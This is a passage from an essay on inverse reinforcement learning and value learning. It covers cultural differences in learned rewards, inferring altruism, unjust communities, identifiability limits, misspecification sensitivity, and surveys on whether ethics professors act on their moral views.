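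Sharing also changed quickly. In round 2, a random half of participants played with a program that gave them onions, and the rest played with one that never did. In round 3, those who had received help shared at least twice as much per soup as they had in round 1, while the others hardly changed. The difference between White and Latino participants was statistically significant only in round 1. A reward learned from round 1 may therefore describe how people treat a stranger who has not yet done anything for them, rather than a lasting cultural value.

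Participants received a flat payment, so sharing reduced their points but not their earnings. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

The success in the donation task depended partly on the researchers, who decided by hand that "other agent has onion" in the kitchen corresponds to "other agent has the resource" in the new task, and that "onions in pot" corresponds to "I have the resource". Once the weights were carried over, the two agents differed only in how much they valued the other agent having money, so the one with the higher weight gave more. It is unknown whether the human participants would have donated in the same pattern, and people who share onions in one setting may not share money in another. Oliveira and colleagues propose testing this. They also cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently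 when the researcher framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

### What a value means and how much it weighs

People who disagree about what to do may still agree on what their values mean. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses this to learn from a community without reducing it to an average. The method learns one shared meaning for each value and a separate set of weights for each person.

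They illustrate the idea with two routes across a city. The short route through the centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Everyone accepts these scores. A traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets

$$\text{centre: } 2(-1.8)-2.0=-5.6, \qquad \text{motorway: } 2(-2.1)-1.2=-5.4,$$

and takes the motorway, even though the centre is better on the value this traveller weighs more heavily. With three times the weight on efficiency, the totals are −7.4 and −7.5, and the traveller goes through the centre. An observer who saw only the two choices might think that the travellers disagreed about what sustainability is.

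To learn the shared meanings, the program asks experts to compare pairs of action sequences on one value at a time and say how much better one is than the other. For each value, it fits a reward function to these comparisons. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to find each person's weights.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose weights they knew. In a firefighting task, the agents balanced professionalism against "proximity", meaning saving as many people as possible even at great risk. The program recovered their weights to within about 0.002. A second task used a map of roads in Shanghai, where the fastest roads also tended to save fuel. One agent gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The program inferred weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. These weights produced the same routes as the true ones, so the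 agent's behaviour could not have revealed the mistake. An observer of real drivers could likewise conclude that a whole city cares about the environment when its people only want to get home quickly.

The method assumes that a community agrees on what its values mean. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that this can fail. To some people fairness means a balance of give and take, and to others it means an equal division of work. They name multicultural societies as a limitation and warn that the choice of a society's representatives may be biased. For example, the experts who define professionalism for firefighters will probably be firefighters, and the people they rescue might define it differently.

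### Setting the level of altruism

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate what people want for themselves from how much they care about others. In a group of $n$ people, they write person $i$'s reward as

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r_k.$$

Here $r_i$ is what the person wants for themselves, and $\lambda_i$ is their level of altruism. Someone with $\lambda_i=0$ ignores other people. Someone with a positive $\lambda_i$ wants others to do well, and someone with a negative $\lambda_i$ wants them to do badly.

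Watching one group is usually not enough to separate people's altruism from their personal rewards. If a chef keeps passing onions to a colleague who loves cooking, the chef may care about the colleague or may just enjoy passing onions. An observer can find out by pairing the chef with someone who dislikes cooking. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, if each person appears in two groups that differ enough, an observer can identify everyone's altruism exactly and their personal rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the observer knows each group's equilibrium behaviour, which real recordings only approximate.

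Researchers tested a method for estimating altruism from demonstrations in a simulated kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs, two of whom worked each shift. With recordings of all three pairs, the method's error was 0.008, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. With the same amount of data from a single pair, the error was 0.076. They could then replace a chef with an AI partner and set its altruism to any level. Although every demonstration came from a selfish or spiteful chef, the AI partner helped its colleague almost as well as one that knew the colleague's true reward.

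This improves on copying the average, and it gives Russell's idea of serving preferences without copying conduct a method that works in simulation. However, someone has to choose $\lambda$, and even "equal concern" is ambiguous. In a group of five, $\lambda=1$ gives the other four people together as much weight as oneself, so each of them counts a quarter as much as oneself. Giving each of them the same weight as oneself requires $\lambda=4$.

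Baum's three questions also apply to the formula. The sum includes only members of the group, so whoever defines the group decides who has standing. The rewards must be measured on a common scale before they can be added, and in the experiments that scale ran from 0 to 1. Averaging the others' rewards is an aggregation rule that lets a large benefit to one person outweigh small harms to several.

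The model also treats altruism as a fixed trait that doesn't depend on who the other people are. Oliveira and colleagues found that participants shared more after receiving help, which suggests that real altruism is less stable. Most people also care more about their families than about strangers.

### When the community is unjust

A machine that learns from a community may learn its injustices. In early 1955, bus drivers in Montgomery, Alabama, regularly ordered Black passengers to give up their seats to White passengers. An IRL system that learned from those drivers would have learned to give the same orders. If it had learned from the passengers instead, using features that left out the threat of arrest, it would have inferred that Black passengers preferred to stand. More data would not have helped, because the practice was common. The jury theorem would not apply either, because it requires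 independent errors, and people who grow up with the same prejudice do not make independent errors.

Oliveira and colleagues recognise the danger, noting that children pick up racial bias by watching adults. They suggest filters to block behaviour that is discriminatory, illegal or contrary to the society's principles. Such filters would often help, but the law in Montgomery required segregation, so a filter would have needed a standard from some source other than the drivers or the law to block the drivers' behaviour.

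A better defence of learning from communities is that Montgomery's drivers were only part of the community. Black residents also belonged to it, and they had the most at stake. If they had had equal standing, and someone had asked what they wanted instead of watching what they did under threat, the result would have been very different. The same defence applies to the village children who don't drive. On this view, a designer who ends up with an unjust practice has left people out or measured their values badly.

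The answer is strong, but equal standing is not always enough. A majority can outvote a minority even when everybody counts equally, and many small preferences for a better seat might together outweigh the humiliation of a few people. So the aggregation rule also has to protect people from such outcomes, for example by not letting a vote override certain rights. Villin and Dimitrakakis's method would help with indifference, because a designer could raise the level of concern for others, but it would not remove a passenger's wish to sit apart from Black people if the program had learned that wish as part of $r_i$.

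Each of these repairs relies on a moral premise that the designers did not learn from the community's behaviour, such as that everyone's interests count equally. The defender can accept this because the premise is modest. The premise also favours the community view over a panel of outside experts, who may be just as prejudiced and have less reason to listen to the people they harm.

A defender might add that communities reform themselves, and that a machine that keeps learning will adopt the reforms. Oliveira and colleagues describe culture as a cycle in which people continually shape and adopt values. But a machine that enforces current practice also affects future behaviour. If automated buses had enforced segregated seating, later recordings would have shown even more people complying with it.

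### Who draws the boundary?

Learning from a community requires first deciding who belongs to it. Oliveira and colleagues used the categories "White" and "Latino", and defined "Latino" to include anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there. This definition puts a recent arrival from Bolivia in the same group as a Texan whose great-grandparents came from Mexico.

Oliveira and colleagues report that men shared about 10% more than women in round 1, an effect twice the size of the one between the cultural groups. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants, but the cultural difference remained significant after the researchers took account of age, gender and politics. Still, if the size of a difference justified building separate robots, there would be a better case for a men's robot and a women's robot than for a White one and a Latino one. Few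 people would want either pair, because treating a customer as the average of their sex or ethnic group is stereotyping, even when the average is accurate.

For private matters, the machine could learn from the person it serves and use group averages only as a first guess. For shared matters, the choice of whom to learn from should depend on whom the machine affects. A hospital's care robot affects patients, staff and visitors of every background, so they are the people to consult about how it behaves on the ward. People can still dispute who should be included. The neighbours may complain that the robot's delivery van blocks their street, and the hospital cannot tell whether their claim is fair by studying the behaviour of the people it has already decided to include.

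## Can an expert's mistakes be told apart from the expert's values?

Once a carmaker has settled whose driving to record, it still has to interpret the recordings, and the people in them will make mistakes. Suppose a driver meets pedestrians at the same crossing every day and stops for 60% of them. Let $d$ be the amount by which stopping is better than driving on, according to the driver's own values. Under the Boltzmann-rational model,

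$$P(\text{stop})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}=0.6,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta d=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.405.$$

The record determines only the product of $d$ and the rationality parameter $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 1, then $d$ is 0.41. If $\beta$ is 0.1, then $d$ is 4.05, so the driver cares ten times as much about stopping but is much less reliable at acting on that preference. If $\beta$ is −0.1, then $d$ is −4.05, so the driver would rather not stop but tends to pick the option they like less. All three drivers stop 60% of the time, so watching for longer will not tell them apart.

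The difference between 0.41 and 4.05 may not matter, since a car that maximises either reward will always stop, but a car with a reward of −4.05 for stopping never will. Researchers normally rule out the negative reward by requiring $\beta$ to be positive, which seems safe for most drivers. But the smoker who wants to quit takes the worse option almost every day, as if $\beta$ were negative for that one choice. An observer who assumes $\beta$ is positive will conclude that the smoker is happy to smoke.

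### Any behaviour fits any values

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem extends far beyond one parameter. Like Shah and colleagues, they treat a person as a planner $p$ combined with a reward function $R$. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases, and an observer can learn at most the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$.

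If the planner can be any function from rewards to policies, every reward fits every policy $\pi$, because one possible planner returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. So even a complete account of what someone would do in every situation rules out no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a result of Everitt and colleagues, that whatever policy a machine then adopts, its loss under some reward that fits the evidence is at least half the worst possible loss.

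The usual answer to results like this is to prefer simple explanations. A planner that ignores the reward seems like a cheat, and one might hope that a taste for simplicity would exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it does the opposite. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Three explanations of a driver's behaviour are then very simple:

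- The driver wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The driver wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing.
- The driver hates exactly what they are doing and always chooses the worst option.

These three explanations are simple because each can be built from any explanation $(p,R)$ that fits the driver, including the shortest one. A short extra program can apply $p$ to $R$ to obtain $\pi$, and another can turn $\pi$ into any of the three, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever $\pi$ does and 0 to everything else. So each of the three is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation.

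A sensible explanation has no such guarantee. It has to reproduce the driver's behaviour and specify which parts are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence people's judgement. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include many details like this.

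Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture. One objection is that many biases might follow from a simple principle, such as making good use of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. They reply that nobody knows how to apply such a principle in practice, and that doing so would assume people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure it. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character, so the argument requires a reasonable language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

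Another part of their argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Define the planner $-p$ as the one that treats any reward as $p$ would treat its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

Suppose an observer has found the sensible explanation of a driver's behaviour, which is that the driver wants to avoid pedestrians and is fairly good at it. The opposite explanation, that the driver wants to hit pedestrians and is consistently bad at it, fits the behaviour equally well. It adds only two minus signs, so the observer can't use simplicity to choose between them.

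### The assumptions people already make

People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must already share some normative assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards a person is likely to have.

An observer needs more than one such assumption to rule out the strange explanations above. The assumption that people usually choose well rules out the driver who always picks the worst option, but not the driver who wants to do exactly what they are doing, because that driver is perfectly rational. Ruling out the second driver takes an assumption about rewards, for instance that drivers care about delay and injury and don't value each turn of the wheel for its own sake.

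It also helps to watch people whose aims are known, as Shah and colleagues did with their simulated demonstrators. Suppose a driving game pays players for giving way in one round and for speed in the next. A player following a fixed routine would drive the same way in both, and a perverse player would speed up when paid to give way. If the player does neither, the observer has good evidence about how the player plans in the game, but must still assume that the player plans the same way outside it.

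Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem either, because the policy in the theorem covers everything a person does, including what they say. To treat the smoker's statement "I want to quit" as evidence of a wish to quit, an observer has to assume that people mostly mean such things. Nearly everyone would accept this assumption, but the observer cannot establish it from the recording.

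People's judgements of rationality are also a limited guide to which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard principle of rational choice. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the machine's designers had to label those choices as mistakes or as expressions of values, the labels would depend partly on whom they asked and when.

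### Better predictions, worse values

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a model can predict behaviour better without capturing values better, so choosing the most predictive model may not avoid these difficulties. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person simply enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if it is slightly wrong about how the person pursues the goal and misses two days, it scores 98. An engineer choosing by accuracy will then pick the model that is wrong about what the person wants.

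Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a model with the right goal should eventually predict behaviour more accurately, since goals affect the details of what people do. For example, a student revising for an exam reads differently from someone reading for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not certain, because simple language models that treated text as a string of words had predicted the next word better than models built on grammatical structure, even though linguists had good reasons to believe in that structure.

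They also simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and writes it on the last day. One model assumed that the person's choices were good apart from random noise. After six days, it gave a very high probability that the person didn't care about the paper. When the person finally wrote it, that probability returned to about where it had started, because the model now treated the whole record as noise. A second model, which also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never gave a high probability that the person didn't care. Both models used the same data, and the second did better because someone had thought of procrastination in advance.

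### What the standard models tolerate

No realistic model of a person will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know how wrong it can be. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors in the model leave the inferred reward essentially unchanged. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

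The model that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator fails both standards under any misspecification at all. The Boltzmann model does better. It meets the stronger standard if the only mistake is the wrong positive value of $\beta$. To see how, return to the driver who can remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of injury with a 10-second delay or, on another day, a 30-second detour. Suppose the driver's true weight on an injury is 20,000 seconds and the true $\beta$ is 0.1. The driver accepts the delay 73% of the time and the detour 27% of the time, which correspond to log-odds of 1 and −1. An observer who believes that $\beta$ is 0.5 and leaves both weights free, $a$ for a second and $b$ for an injury, has to solve

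$$0.5\Big(\frac{b}{1000}-10a\Big)=1,\qquad 0.5\Big(\frac{b}{1000}-30a\Big)=-1.$$

The solution is $a=0.2$ and $b=4{,}000$. Both weights are five times too small, but an injury is still worth 20,000 seconds. If the observer had fixed $a$ at 1 and looked only at the 10-second delay, the estimate would have been 12,000 seconds. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds for an observer who estimates the scale of the whole reward from the data. It also covers only positive values of $\beta$, so it can't distinguish a driver with $\beta=0.1$ from one with $\beta=-0.1$.

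Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more. The driver may be steady in the morning and erratic at night, so that no single $\beta$ is correct. The inferred reward will still have the right best policies if, in every situation, the driver takes the best action more often than any worse one and takes every action at least occasionally. This condition is a precise version of the idea that people are good enough to learn from. The smoker doesn't meet it, and neither does anyone else who usually gives in to the same temptation.

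A machine that cannot work out the best policy has to compare imperfect ones, so meeting only the weaker standard may not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that in most complex environments a machine cannot work out the best policy.

A third common model, in which the demonstrator is optimal apart from a bonus for randomness, lies somewhere between the other two. None of the three is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of the effects of the demonstrator's actions. This is a serious limitation, since researchers often choose the discount rate fairly arbitrarily.

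### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. The same is true of a small mistake about the effects of actions. Their measure of distance between two rewards is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. In 2022 Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to a nearly correct reward.

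A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a person multiplies the value of a reward one step away by 0.90, and an observer thinks the figure is 0.91. From the person's choices, the observer works out that some option is worth 5 to them. One reward that fits is an immediate loss of 905 followed by a gain of 1,000:

$$-905+0.91\times 1000=5,\qquad\text{but}\qquad -905+0.90\times 1000=-5.$$

This reward makes the option a loss at the person's real discount rate, so a machine that used the reward would avoid what the person chose.

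The example depends on two huge amounts that nearly cancel. If the observer knew that the later gain or loss could not exceed 10, the same mistake about the discount rate would change the option's value by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the designer then has to make sure the true reward is still among those allowed.

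They also prove that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. If one driver stops for 50.1% of pedestrians and another for 49.9%, and $\beta$ is 1, the inferred reward for stopping is 0.004 for the first driver and −0.004 for the second. The drivers behave almost identically, but a car that maximised the first reward would always stop, and a car that maximised the second would never stop.

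The observer would need to know how erratic the drivers are to know whether this mistake is trivial. Drivers with such weak preferences lose little if the car gets them wrong, but the weakness is inferred from $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.001, the values are 4 and −4, and each driver cares a great deal but acts almost at random.

An observer's mistakes about a person's options can be equally damaging. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer who wrongly thinks someone could have taken an action may infer that the person strongly wished not to take it. For example, a driver who slides through a crossing on ice may appear determined not to stop. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues that found catastrophic errors in some such cases.

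### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also begin with a worst case. They show that in tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle, an arbitrarily small error in the observer's model of the demonstrator can lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward, with a squared error in the reward's parameters of more than half the largest possible. This can happen with any model and any finite set of demonstrations.

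Their construction is designed to mislead the observer. Suppose people choose a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ determines whether they prefer low numbers (when $\theta$ is near 0) or high ones (when it is near 1). The observer sees a single choice, say 0.9, and infers that $\theta$ is high. But this person prefers low numbers, apart from an unusual attraction to those very close to 0.9. Because that range is so narrow, the person's behaviour overall is almost indistinguishable from what the observer's model predicts. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to turn up in practice, which seems right, since someone drawn to 0.9 would normally like 0.89 as well.

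They therefore look for a condition that excludes such cases. It is called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as an option becomes more valuable to someone, they must not go back to choosing it less. If you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, for instance, making the chocolate better should not make you switch to vanilla. Under this condition, and assuming that a single reward fits the data best,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

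The left-hand side is the expected squared error in the reward's parameters. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's real choice probabilities $\pi^*$ differ from the model's $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. If designers halve this average divergence, they halve the upper limit on the expected squared error in the reward's parameters.

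The guarantee is weaker when $c$ is smaller. For a Boltzmann-rational driver with $\beta=1$, $c$ is at most $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of stopping. If the driver stops 60% of the time, $c$ is at most 0.24 and $2/c$ is at least about 8. If the observer must also allow for drivers who stop 99% of the time, $c$ is at most about 0.01 and $2/c$ is at least about 200. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the most consistent experts, because their behaviour reveals little about how much they care.

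Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount rate. Their formula for this limit includes the largest reward possible in one step, so it covers amounts as large as 905 and 1,000 only if the designer allows rewards that large. The limit can still be very loose. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.91, it is 8.9. By comparison, if two people choose between two options and one goes left 99% of the time and the other 1%, their divergence is only 4.5.

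### Simulated biases and ten real players

The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. Hong and colleagues began with small grid worlds in which an agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or risk getting trapped in lava on the way to a more valuable goal. The observer had to infer how valuable the goal was. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others cared too little about the future, but the observer assumed they had neither bias. The error in the inferred value grew gradually with the bias, and no small bias produced a terrible estimate.

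They then used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was from how the pilot flew. The results for simulated pilots who misjudged the power of their engines showed the same reassuring pattern.

Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded ten real people playing a simplified version of the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre. An observer who assumed the players flew well would therefore place the pad too close to the crash site. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal pilot to produce increasingly accurate models of them. More accurate models gave smaller errors in the inferred position of the pad.

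This is useful evidence that real human mistakes need not behave like the worst case. But the researchers combined ten people into a single policy, and the unknown reward was one number. They could measure the error only because they had placed the pad themselves and so knew where it was, whereas nobody has a similar record of what the smoker values.

Skalse and Abate object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error, because two rewards can have very similar parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders, as 0.004 and −0.004 do for the driver. They also point out that in most real cases many rewards fit the data equally well, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and describe a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. They warn that a designer who relied on their bound in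 such a case could get a catastrophic result without knowing it.

### Biases that help the observer

The example of the over-optimistic person near a hole comes from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality*. Hong and colleagues summarise the paper's wider finding that an observer who knows a demonstrator's type of irrationality can make better inferences than an optimal demonstrator would allow.

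Inconsistent choices can help reveal a person's values. A perfectly rational driver always accepts the 10-second delay, whether avoiding an injury is worth 11,000 seconds to them or 29,000. With $\beta=0.1$, a driver accepts it 52% of the time if the figure is 11,000, 73% if it is 20,000 and 87% if it is 29,000. An observer who knows $\beta$ can therefore estimate the figure from how often the driver slows down.

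The benefit depends on having the right model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Chan and colleagues tested many biases from the psychological literature. They found that a wrong model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrank as the model improved. These results are a good reason to study human biases in detail, but they don't explain how an observer could tell from behaviour alone which bias someone has. The planner-reward theorem implies that some outside assumption will always be necessary.

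### People who are still learning

Some apparent mistakes are sensible steps in learning a task. A new driver may take a longer route to find out whether the traffic is lighter there. An observer who assumes that the driver knows the roads will conclude that the driver either made a mistake or likes long drives.

Pooling early and late behaviour can also hide what a learner wants. Suppose a driver stops for 40% of pedestrians in the first month, 60% after six months and 90% after a year, because they get better at noticing people in time. If the observer has equal amounts of data from each period, the average is 63%, which at $\beta=1$ implies stopping is worth 0.55. The final month alone implies 2.2, four times as much.

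Hong and colleagues simulated this in Lunar Lander with pilots whose training they had cut short, but whom the observer treated as fully trained. The closer the pilots were to finishing training, the smaller the error in the inferred reward, again with no sudden failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantees for learning agents also rely on the assumption that people improve.

That assumption is reasonable when practice gives clear feedback, as it does in landing a spacecraft, but it is less reliable at the crossing. A driver who goes from stopping 90% of the time to stopping 40% may have become careless, learned that most pedestrians wait, or stopped caring. The order of the recordings shows that the driver changed, but the observer has to decide whether the change was an improvement.

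### Information the observer doesn't have

An expert can also look inconsistent because the observer knows less than the expert did. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, the doctors seem to prefer B but to choose A by mistake a quarter of the time. A machine that learned this preference and corrected the supposed mistake would give B to everyone.

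Benac and colleagues ask how much missing information it would take to make the doctors' decisions look optimal. Their method first fits one reward function to all the recorded cases. It then freezes that function and gives each case $n$ its own set of adjustments to the reward, $z_n$, which stand for whatever the doctors knew about that patient and the records omit. In outline, it looks for the smallest adjustments that explain the decisions well enough:

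$$\text{minimise } \sum_n \|z_n\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{mismatch with the decisions} \le \zeta.$$

The test used simulated travellers who turned left or right for reasons hidden from the observer. In the area where the travellers had to decide, ordinary IRL predicted 68% of actions correctly, and the new method matched over 99%. The average adjustment was 1.2 when the observer lacked one yes-or-no fact, 1.1 when one fact controlled two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts did. The size of the adjustment therefore tracked the amount of missing information fairly well.

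They also applied the method to real records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. At each step, clinicians could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. When the observer knew only how much time had passed, the average adjustment was 13.7. Adding measurements that were poor predictors of treatment hardly changed it. With all the recorded measurements, it fell to 5.6, so much of the apparent inconsistency was a response to information in the records.

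The remaining 5.6 is harder to interpret. Benac and colleagues assume that the clinicians were close to optimal, so the method treats any unexplained decision as a sign of missing information. If some clinicians routinely undertreated a group of patients, the method could treat that as missing information too. With all the measurements, ordinary IRL matched 63% of the clinicians' decisions and the new method matched 89%. But the new method has up to 120 adjustable numbers for each hospital stay, so we would expect a closer match whether or not the clinicians had good reasons.

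Benac and colleagues say that someone who trusts the records more than the doctors might prefer to conclude that the doctors made mistakes. Their measure is most useful as a warning. If the missing information would have to be very large, a designer should look for better records before correcting the experts.

### Evidence that would separate error from value

The pessimistic theorems are compatible with the less pessimistic experimental results because the observer starts with more information in the experiments. Armstrong and Mindermann place no restrictions on the planner. Skalse and Abate fix a model of the planner but allow almost any reward, and they require a guarantee that holds in every case. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the observer knew what kind of thing the demonstrator wanted and had to infer only one number.

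When the task is landing a spacecraft or keeping to a lane, the designer knows its purpose and can check the result, as in the experiments. Human values in general are more like the theorems, since nobody has a complete list of what people care about or can look up the right answer afterwards. The worst cases may be rare with human values too, but a designer would have little chance of noticing one.

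Still, a designer can collect data that would help more than further records of the same behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans note that internet companies mostly have short snapshots of many people, which makes it hard to tell a stage in someone's plan from a difference in what they want. Long records of the same people would help with the person who works for 99 days towards a goal, and records of what experts could see would help with the doctors. With the driver, an observer could change one thing at a time, for example by explaining the true risk of an injury. If the driver then stops far more often, the earlier behaviour was probably due to a false belief.

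Changing how well people can think may help determine the sign of $\beta$. Suppose the driver who stops 60% of the time gets a good night's sleep, and that sleep makes people better at getting what they want. If the driver wants to stop and sleep raises $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2, they will stop 69% of the time. If the driver wants not to stop and sleep moves $\beta$ from −0.1 to −0.05, they will stop 55% of the time. An observer who sees 69% could still hold that the driver wants not to stop, but only by supposing that sleep makes this driver worse at getting what they want. Few people would believe that, although no recording could refute it.

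Such tests leave some doubt, because some biases persist even when people are rested, informed and experienced. But if a driver knows the risk, is wide awake, has driven for years and still stops for only 60% of pedestrians, an observer has far less reason to think that failing to stop for the other 40% is a mistake.

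## Do experts act on the values they hold?

Suppose an observer asks the driver who stops for 60% of pedestrians what drivers ought to do, and the driver says they should always stop. A carmaker then has to decide whether to trust the driver's answer or behaviour.

A few disagreements like this would do little harm if they were random slips, but much more if skilled or thoughtful people regularly acted against their beliefs. Researchers have looked for this pattern mostly among people whose job is to think about right and wrong.

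### Ethicists at dinner and at the polls

If moral reflection brought people's conduct into line with their values, ethics professors should be especially likely to act on theirs. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Rust sent a survey to 980 professors at universities in five US states, and 58% replied. They compared the answers of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. Respondents rated various actions on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, then answered questions about their own behaviour. The detailed figures are in the 2011 draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*.

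Schwitzgebel and Rust could check some of the answers. They had state voting records, and over almost a year they sent professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating mammal meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Rated giving 10% of income to charity as good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
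| Share of income given, among donors (geometric mean) | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Rated regularly donating blood as good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Rated not being a registered organ donor as bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Had a donor symbol on their driving licence | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Rated not consistently answering student emails as bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
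| Test emails answered, out of three | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The ethicists held the most demanding views on eating meat, giving to charity, and donating blood and organs, but they did not clearly behave better on any item. Schwitzgebel and Rust also gave each person a point for each of seven kinds of good behaviour. The ethicists averaged 4.4, the other philosophers 4.3 and the other professors 4.5, differences that could easily be due to chance.

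An IRL system trained on these professors' meals would learn very little about their views on eating meat. Based on one evening's dinners, the ethicists would seem slightly more in favour of eating meat than the other philosophers, although far more of the ethicists condemn it. The ethicists' views did make some difference to what they ate. Among those who rated eating meat as morally bad, 27% had still eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of the other ethicists.

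The charity results are stranger, because people's stated standards were less closely related to their giving among ethicists, who had thought hardest about how much to give, than among professors outside philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked what share of income a typical professor should give, and compared each person's answer with what they reported giving. The correlation was 0.62 for professors outside philosophy and 0.33 for ethicists, so the stated standard accounts for about 38% of the variation in giving in the first group and 11% in the second.

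Voting showed the opposite pattern. All three groups voted about equally often, but ethicists who thought voting very important voted more than ethicists who didn't (a correlation of 0.36), while among professors outside philosophy there was no relationship (0.01). This could mean that the ethicists were better at acting on their values, but Schwitzgebel and Rust point out that it also fits another explanation, in which something other than reflection determines how often professors vote and ethicists then adjust their opinions to match. If so, when a person's stated values match their conduct, an observer may be seeing only that the person has come to approve of what they already do.

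A low correlation between people's views and their behaviour doesn't prove hypocrisy. It measures whether differences in views go with differences in behaviour, and it can be low because people differ little in either. Nearly nine in ten of all the respondents said that voting is good, and about 96% of those with matching records had voted in the 2008 presidential election, so most of them were doing what they approved of.

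### How far the ethicists' example reaches

Other researchers repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most items, though this time their views were sometimes more lenient too. The exception was eating meat, which ethicists disapproved of more strongly than professors outside philosophy did and also reported doing less. The gap between moral opinion and conduct therefore varies by place and subject.

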